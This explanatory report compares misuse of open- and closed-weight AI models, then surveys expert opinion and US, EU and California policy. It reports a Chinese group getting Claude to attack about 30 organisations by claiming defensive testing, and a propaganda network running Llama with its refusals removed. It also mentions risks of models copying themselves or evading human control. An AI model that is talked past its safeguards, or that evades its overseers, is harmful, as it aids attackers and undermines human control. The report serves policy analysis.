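A closed model offers no protection against abuse that its developer allows. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok, a closed model, to digitally undress women in photographs, and often posted the results publicly. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Stability AI could not restrict Stable Diffusion in this way because people had already downloaded the model's weights.

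### A propaganda network that changed models

One Russian influence operation has used both open-weight and closed models. DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and helped spread invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. Its operators mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when they began using a language model to rewrite them. A disclaimer left in one article identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.

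*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI as in their busiest earlier period. They also covered a wider range of subjects, because they could take a story from Fox News or Russian state media and have the model add the slant they wanted. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time, so AI might not explain the whole increase.

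These results count somewhat against Kapoor and Narayanan, because cheaper writing did let the operators produce more. But the AI articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look real. The stories that spread widely were a few carefully made fictions, such as the claim, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

Recorded Future (2024), a security company, linked DC Weekly to a larger network it calls CopyCop. It named the site's reported owner as John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, who denied that his later websites were part of a Russian operation. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future reported that the network had set up more than 300 websites that year by September. The company concluded that the operators were very likely running an uncensored version of Llama 3, with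 8 billion weights, on their own servers. The US Treasury had said that Russian military intelligence paid for Dougan's servers.

The network had already used a closed model for this work in 2023, so it didn't depend on Llama. But Dougan had complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news, and he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model on. He could fine-tune an open model without OpenAI or anyone else being able to close his account.

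Dougan seems to have given up some quality by using a model with its refusals removed. Recorded Future thought that removing refusals could make a model worse at following instructions. The operators published articles in which the model had output a note that the source text was unclear, and these mistakes were part of the evidence against them. Investigators also found a login page for a program used to chat with self-hosted models, and Dougan let a French television crew film code that ran a local model.

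The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also lists the case. The entry relies on a press article about the same investigation, so it isn't independent evidence for the finding.

### Why known cases can't rank open and closed models

In January 2025 Google published a report on how state-linked hackers and propagandists were using Gemini. Google had found groups from more than 20 countries, and Iranian groups used the model most. The groups used it to research targets, translate text and fix code. Google judged that it made them more productive without giving them new abilities.

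Anthropic reported a more serious case that November, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The hackers told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, although some of the passwords it listed as found didn't work.

Both companies could write these reports because the hackers' requests passed through their servers. If the same people had run Qwen or R1 on their own machines, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have seen nothing. The victims might still have discovered the break-ins, but a stolen file or a malicious script rarely shows which model the hackers used.

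Unequal detection can greatly distort the public record. Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse closed models and another 1,000 misuse open ones. If investigators discover and publish 10% of the closed-model cases and 1% of the open-model cases, the record will contain 100 of the former and 10 of the latter, even though misuse is equally common. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the totals. Companies also choose which cases to publish.

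The figures from Lin and colleagues have a similar weakness. They found their 198 free projects on public hosting sites and noted that it was hard to identify the model behind a service that ran on its seller's own server. Their count is good evidence that closed models were useful to criminals, but it can't measure how many criminals were using open models privately.

Matt Salganik, a colleague of Kapoor and Narayanan, raised this problem with them in 2023. He said that wildlife biologists adjust their counts for species that are hard to spot, and that malicious users might be hard to spot too. One of the two replied that this was unlikely, because software can detect AI-written text fairly well across a large sample even when it is wrong about individual messages. The spam study later used this method. But the method works only on text that investigators can collect, and it doesn't show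 whether the text came from an open or a closed model.

Misuse is much easier to notice when it produces propaganda or abusive images, which other people can find wherever the model ran. In May 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Nobody had been monitoring the image generator. Investigators learned of him from Instagram, where he had allegedly sent such images to a boy. Someone who uses a private model to plan an attack but never carries it out may leave no evidence.

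Careful operators are also harder to catch. In June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) noticed fewer traces of AI in CopyCop's articles and interpreted this as an attempt to hide the use of AI. Later evidence that CopyCop used Llama makes concealment a more likely explanation than a drop in AI use.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

By the end of 2025, no open-weight model was publicly known to have helped someone cause mass deaths. Selection effects are a weaker objection here, since thousands of deaths would be hard to miss even if the attacker's use of AI stayed hidden. The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that publishing the models of 2023 to 2025 did not quickly make such attacks common. It is weaker evidence against the warning from Seger and colleagues, who were mainly worried about later models.

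It also can't rule out a large increase in a small risk. In his 2024 interview with Filan, Ladish said that bioterrorism is rare mainly because few capable people want to kill large numbers of others, and that AI tools could perhaps multiply the number of capable people by ten. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a major attack would otherwise happen once in 30 years on average, and that open models made it ten times as frequent. The expected rate would then be one attack every three years. From LLaMA's leak to the end of 2025 is about 2.8 years, and the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be:

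e^(−2.8/3) ≈ 0.39

Even if the risk had risen tenfold, there would still be a 39% chance of a quiet period. For R1, available for less than a year, the chance would be about 73%. The laboratory trial with novices is more informative, since its results make a tenfold gain from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

The record is an even weaker guide to stronger models, because a small improvement in reliability can greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it will complete a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. At 97% per step, it will succeed about 38% of the time. Someone who watched only for completed attacks would see almost none from the first model and might conclude that the second was safe to publish.

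## Expert surveys and forecasts

Governments and funders have relied partly on expert judgement because nobody can count the attacks a future model might make possible. Well-known researchers who speak to journalists are a poor sample of experts, because people with strong opinions are more likely to speak up. Surveys put the same questions to many more people. The longest-running series of AI surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

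### What AI researchers were worried about

In October 2023, seven months after the LLaMA leak, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those it reached, 2,778 people (15%) replied. About half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the final analysis.

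In one scenario, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Of the researchers who rated it, 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Two other scenarios involved AI with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system's badly set goals cause a catastrophe, and in the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. Grace and colleagues give the exact shares for these two only in a chart. They report in the text that every scenario was above 30%, and neither of these two is among the five highest they list.

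AI Impacts asked about the same kinds of scenario in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The survey received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives a single range for three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, October 2023 | December 2024 |
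|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 73% | 69% to 72% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | 69% to 72% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | 69% to 72% |
| AI with the wrong goals (two scenarios) | More than 30% each | 46% and 43% |

Concern about dangerous groups fell by one to four points between the two surveys, though with samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about three. Mixtral and Llama 3.1, which were much stronger than earlier open-weight models, came out between the surveys, but researchers did not become noticeably more worried. However, the scenario doesn't mention open weights, so respondents could just as well have been thinking of terrorists using a closed model such as ChatGPT.

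In the later survey, researchers were clearly more likely to express concern about dangerous groups than about AI with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues warn that a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. The answers therefore don't establish that researchers considered misuse the greater danger. Someone might rate engineered viruses above an AI takeover because viruses seem more likely, while still believing that a takeover would be far worse.

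Other questions in the 2023 survey suggest that researchers took misalignment seriously. One group gave a median estimate of 10% for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of those asked about the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, although they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The survey also found that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but this is little evidence of whether misuse or misalignment concerned them more, because the survey's definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI.

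Later polls asked people to choose between dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for the period up to 2030. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% picked "dangerous capabilities", a category that can involve either misuse or misalignment. Cybernews, a computer security news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% of them named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, ahead of economic and political effects at 28.2% and then alignment. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys.

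### Disagreement behind the medians

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Respondents disagreed more than the median alone might suggest, with 47% putting the likelihood at 10% or more.

Medians can also exaggerate a change in opinion. By December 2024 the median answer to this question had doubled from 5% to 10%. Yet across all versions of the extinction question, the share of researchers answering 10% or more had risen only from about 47% to 51%. Because people tend to give round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half say at least 10%.

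Some of the disagreement is between professions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A survey's result for "AI experts" as a whole therefore depends on how many of each group it includes.

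It also depends on who replies. AI Impacts described its survey vaguely in the invitations, so as not to attract mainly people with strong views on AI risk, and offered each participant $50. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to matter much. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it less likely that committed campaigners dominated the sample. But nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered. If only 53% of them shared the concern about dangerous groups, the true figure for everyone AI Impacts reached would be:

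0.15 × 73% + 0.85 × 53% ≈ 56%

That would still be a majority, but a much smaller one. Portfolio also reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

A sample of volunteers can be much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University using an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap with the AI Impacts survey, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably unusually worried about AI.

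The wording of a question also matters a good deal. The median for extinction caused by loss of control was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the first outcome is one form of the second. AI Impacts asked different people each question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Leaving the question open can have the opposite effect. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

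### A forecast of man-made epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question than AI Impacts had and requested probabilities instead of levels of concern. Its 2025 study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The numbers here come from the institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

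Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They included professors from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshop attendees were presumably already interested in the danger, so the sample may have been more worried than biologists in general.

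Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026, and under other scenarios about protective measures.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
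| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed frontier models, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI capabilities. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths is equivalent to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

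These forecasts are conditional, so they don't show that AI would cause the whole increase. If a model matched the best virologists by early 2026, AI would have advanced faster than most participants expected, and they might have raised their estimates partly for that reason.

Most participants thought no model would match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that later helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. The median expert's forecasts implied that this result would make a major epidemic five times as likely. The experts may not have believed that the risk had reached 1.5%, however, because they could have taken the unexpectedly early result as a sign that the test was easier than it looked.

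In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the superforecasters were more accurate. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major man-made outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

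This increase is smaller than the one the earlier experts associated with the virology test, even though a fivefold improvement in real laboratory work would be much more direct evidence of danger. The forecasters may have started from a higher baseline the second time, since some of the worrying test results had already arrived. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the 1.5% as settled.

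### How much of the reduction comes from closed weights

The fall to 0.4% has obvious appeal for people who want to restrict open-weight models. The correct comparison is with 1.25%, the estimate for a scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza, not the 1.5% from the virology test. AI added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline in that scenario, and the protective measures together removed 0.85 of those points, or about nine-tenths.

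One package of measures required developers to keep frontier models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks. The other required companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and look for suspicious orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much each package contributed. For example, if screening alone had lowered the risk to 0.5%, the restrictions on models would have reduced it by only another fifth, but if screening alone had lowered it to 1%, they would have reduced it by more than half.

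The institute's chart plots the two packages separately, so the study can compare screening with restrictions on models. It can't separate the effect of closed weights from that of protection against jailbreaks, because participants considered them together. Combining them was reasonable, since neither is very effective without the other. But a government that already requires safeguards on closed models can't use the study to estimate how much it would gain by also banning open release.

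Another difficulty is that the restriction applied only to frontier models. Open models have usually reached a given capability some months after closed ones, by which time a model with that capability may no longer count as frontier. Keeping frontier weights closed would then delay the spread of the capability but not prevent it. Screening doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses, although an attacker might still find a supplier who ignores the rules.

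### Opinion before and after LLaMA and R1

No survey appears to have measured expert opinion just before and just after the release of either LLaMA or R1. For LLaMA, the closest substitute is to compare the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, which were fourteen months apart.

Researchers' views of the dangers changed little over that period. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. The share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose from 68% to 70%. Asked separately about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, researchers gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, down from 14%. Their median estimate of when such machines would have an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

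The leak of LLaMA can't explain much of the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it would be hard to prove that it explains any. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and many more people noticed them. The 2022 survey also covered only two of the six conferences and journals included in 2023, although researchers from those two answered much like everyone else in 2023. LLaMA might have made some researchers more worried about misuse without affecting the survey averages, because the questions asked in both years were not about open-weight models.

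AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024, a few weeks before R1's release, and there was no matching survey afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts every month, which should make it easier to see how opinion responds to a particular event, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) appeared ten months after R1. The polls that asked experts to choose between dangers also came after R1 and used different questions. Individual researchers said publicly that one release or the other had changed their plans, but no survey shows how typical they were.

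The institute's follow-up on the laboratory trial is closer to what such a survey would need, because it recorded forecasts before and after people learned something specific. But the forecasters saw one another's estimates as well as the trial's results, and either could have caused their estimates to move noticeably closer together.

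## Government responses to LLaMA and its successors, 2023 to 2024

Officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento had to take positions on open-weight models before most of the trials and surveys had been done. Two US senators complained to Meta in June 2023. Over the next eighteen months, the Biden administration studied whether to restrict the publication of weights and decided to wait, the European Union partially exempted open models from its new AI law, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to consider what other people might do with their models.

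### The senators' letter to Meta

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three weeks earlier. The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and sexual material involving children.

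The senators agreed with supporters of openness that outsiders who have the whole model can find faults and do research that users of GPT-4 or Google's Bard can't, and that closed development might leave a few companies in control of AI. But they thought that, for the time being, a company could update and control a closed model more effectively when people abused it.

The senators' evidence was uneven. In one example, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA had few safeguards, but most fraudsters could write such a note themselves. The senators also claimed that 96% of pornographic fakes feature women, but in the headline they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. The headline dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion came out.

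Their main complaint was stronger because it didn't depend on how dangerous LLaMA was. They wrote that Meta seemed to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release", even though it should have expected the weights to spread.

The senators gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. They asked how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done since the leak, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead. They also asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model was too capable or too large to publish. Two questions were about how Meta used its customers' data and had little to do with the leak.

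Every harm the senators named in the letter was one that people would cause on purpose or that would come from wrong or offensive answers. They did not mention loss of control. They cited OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4 as an example for Meta, but did not ask Meta about a risk that report covers, which is whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, collected objections to the letter. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said LLaMA was weaker than the largest closed models, so he didn't consider its release an unacceptable risk. He added that a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so Meta's decision had made little difference. This second argument is stronger for June than for February, when Meta announced LLaMA and the Emirati model didn't yet exist.

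Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, said spammers would not use language models because they had cheaper methods. The Columbia University study of spam later showed he was wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that senators could pressure companies into closing their models without passing a law. Meta did not give in to any such pressure and went on to release Llama 2.

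### What the 2023 executive order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covered models even if their developers had added safeguards, which matters for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

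Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons or copy itself.

Until the department set other criteria, these duties applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The open models of the time were well below the general threshold. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the usual rule of thumb gives:

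6 × 405 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a third of the threshold, and V3 used about a thirtieth. A company whose model exceeded the threshold could still publish the weights after reporting to the government.

The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy on open weights. It cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The work went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy.

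### Why the Commerce Department advised waiting

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. Under its version of the marginal-risk test, open models had to pose more of a given risk than closed models, and more than other technology, such as search engines or small AI models. Future releases also had to add to the risk from weights already published.

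The third condition lets the baseline rise with every release. NTIA included it because a new restriction can't remove weights that are already online. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another. But the report set no limit on the total risk a series of releases could add.

NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It noted that making such a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought that models might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term.

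OpenAI told NTIA that keeping its models closed helped it stop state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT. NTIA accepted this as an advantage but pointed out that the hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

The harm with the best evidence was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. Much of it came from open image generators with fewer than 10 billion weights, which fell outside the order's definition. NTIA discussed the problem anyway, but a restriction that used the definition would not have covered those generators.

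The agency also considered that foreign rivals could use American weights for military purposes and so get around export controls on chips. But if American companies stopped publishing weights, other countries might build on rivals' models instead.

NTIA compared three policies: restricting model weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It expected restrictions to slow safety research and push investment abroad, and to be less effective if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. The agency chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In an accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented this as support for making powerful models' weights widely available, but the report itself was more cautious and kept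 the option of restrictions open.

### What evidence would have justified restriction

NTIA said the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks of open weights "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It wanted officials to choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses for each danger in advance. Those responses could include restrictions on something other than the model.

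An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask what level of education someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If it took a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If a hobbyist could do it with the same materials, the government would consider restricting models, since it already controlled the materials. If someone with a master's degree could do it with unregulated materials, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

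NTIA offered this grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists, who would have had to decide what counts as being able to make a weapon. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for instance, a few novices completed the central tasks without language models, so a threshold based only on whether some novice can succeed would have been met without any AI.

The larger difficulty is that, as NTIA admitted, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was already public. NTIA therefore proposed testing the best closed models and measuring how long open models usually take to match their abilities, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". The runway was roughly four to eight months when measured in 2026. NTIA's own study took nine months from the president's order to the published report, which recommended gathering more evidence. A government would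 need to agree on its thresholds and legal powers beforehand to act within the runway.

President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirements, which could have given officials early information about closed models. CAISI, a later Commerce Department office, still carried out one part of NTIA's advice by measuring how far open models lagged behind closed ones. No agency appears to have published the thresholds and planned responses that NTIA recommended.

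In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that revived some of the earlier order's work on a voluntary basis. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). For an open-weight model, those 30 days are the last chance to keep the weights from spreading if a test result is worrying.

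### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates developers of "general-purpose" models, a category that includes large language models. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

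Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties, on the reasoning that they publish much of this information anyway. They must still meet the copyright and training-data rules. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or that limit use by very large companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it probably does not qualify. R1's MIT licence has no such condition.

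A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

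Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model released nearly two years later, is about 3% below it. A small error in that estimate could mean the model is actually above the threshold. As training methods improve, more models with a given level of ability fall below a fixed threshold, so the Commission's power to designate them becomes more important.

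Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3, so another company doing the same work at that cost would have stayed well under the limit.

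The rules for general-purpose models began to apply to new releases on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, an open developer of a new model above the threshold therefore has to meet the same safety duties as a closed one. The Act allows the developer to publish the weights but requires it to deal with the model's risks first. Safeguards that a downloader can remove are a weak way to do that.

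### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, dealt more directly with models that other people modify. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. By the estimate above, it would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B or any smaller model.

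The bill was about "critical harms", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. A developer planning to publish the weights of a covered model would have had to:

1. Write a safety plan before training, including how it would test what others could do by fine-tuning the model, removing its safeguards or connecting it to other software.
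2. Carry out the tests before release and keep the results.
3. Take reasonable care to prevent both the model and modified copies from causing critical harm.
4. Withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the original or a modified copy would cause such harm.

An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer would also have needed to be able to shut down the model, but only the copies it controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down a copy on someone else's laptop.

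Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the result and took on responsibility for it. Turning V3 into R1 reportedly cost DeepSeek far less, so even a major change could have left responsibility with the original developer. One muddled clause, read literally, covers smaller amounts of fine-tuning only if they cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap removal of safeguards. The drafters presumably meant to include it, since elsewhere they told developers to test for it.

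The bill also had its own test of marginal risk. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other covered models did not count as sources. A developer therefore could not have defended its release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model of similar size. This would have avoided part of the problem of a rising baseline, though smaller models would still have counted as sources.

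### The dispute and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee and discourage them from sharing models. Supporters replied that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, a familiar legal standard, not to prevent every harm. The blogger thezvi made this point in *Guide to SB 1047* and stressed that the bill did not apply to developers below the $100 million threshold. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener likewise said that the bill would exempt most startups, and that California had to act because Congress was slow. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but found parts of the text concerning or ambiguous.

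Both sides were partly right about open models. The bill did not prohibit publishing weights, and the tests it required were feasible, as OpenAI showed a year later with gpt-oss. But the bill would have restricted open developers more if a test went badly. A company with a closed model could add filters and monitor its customers, while an open developer might have had to withhold the weights. That difference is reasonable if the danger is mass casualties, because the closed company can do more to prevent them. It would be a serious drawback if regulators or courts treated weak evidence of danger as proof of an unreasonable risk.

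The California State Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 in late August. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) lists Elon Musk among its supporters and Nancy Pelosi, a California congresswoman, among its critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, which did not mention open models, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

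The danger of some small models does not by itself justify leaving large ones unregulated. Newsom's worry about thresholds is stronger when applied to replication. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to match two years later. The bill allowed a state agency to change the computing-power threshold from 2027, but it adjusted the dollar threshold only for inflation. A later copy of a dangerous model could therefore have fallen outside the law entirely, although regulators would at least have had the first developer's test results as a warning.

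Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

### Misuse and misalignment in the five documents

All five documents deal with misuse. They differ much more in how they treat misalignment.

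| Document | Harms named | Instrument | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' letter, June 2023 | Spam, fraud, malware, harassment, privacy violations, sexual images | Questions to Meta, with no legal force | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Reports to the government above a threshold; a study of open weights | Part of the definition of a dual-use model; tests for self-copying |
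| NTIA report, July 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images, military use by rivals | Monitoring, with restrictions kept as an option | Set aside in an endnote as speculative |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Partial exemption for open models; safety duties above a threshold | Named in the Act's preamble; covered by a voluntary code for developers |
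| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or a model's own conduct | Testing, audits, and a ban on releases with unreasonable risk | A model's harmful conduct under limited human supervision counts as a critical harm |

SB 1047 was the most specific about misalignment. It covered enormous damage caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. This could also include a system that someone had deliberately set loose, so the bill didn't require anyone to determine whether the cause was misuse or misalignment.

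Of the four later documents, NTIA's report covered the subject least, although the order behind the study had listed evasion of human control as a danger. The agency reasoned that the AI agents of 2024 couldn't carry out complex tasks independently, which was fair at the time. The report's endnote is still useful because it explains how open weights could make misalignment worse by letting people remove a model's safeguards and give it more access to other systems than its developer intended. The agency also expected open models to help researchers study alignment, but did not try to judge which effect would be larger.

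The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a misaligned model, but neither such an order nor SB 1047's shutdown rule would affect copies that people had already downloaded.

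## Government responses to DeepSeek from 2025

When LLaMA leaked, US senators could write to Mark Zuckerberg and expect an answer, but DeepSeek was based in Hangzhou and had published R1 deliberately. A law like SB 1047 would not have stopped it. Governments that disliked the release could limit who used the model at home, try to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, or encourage their own companies to publish something better, and the United States did some of each.

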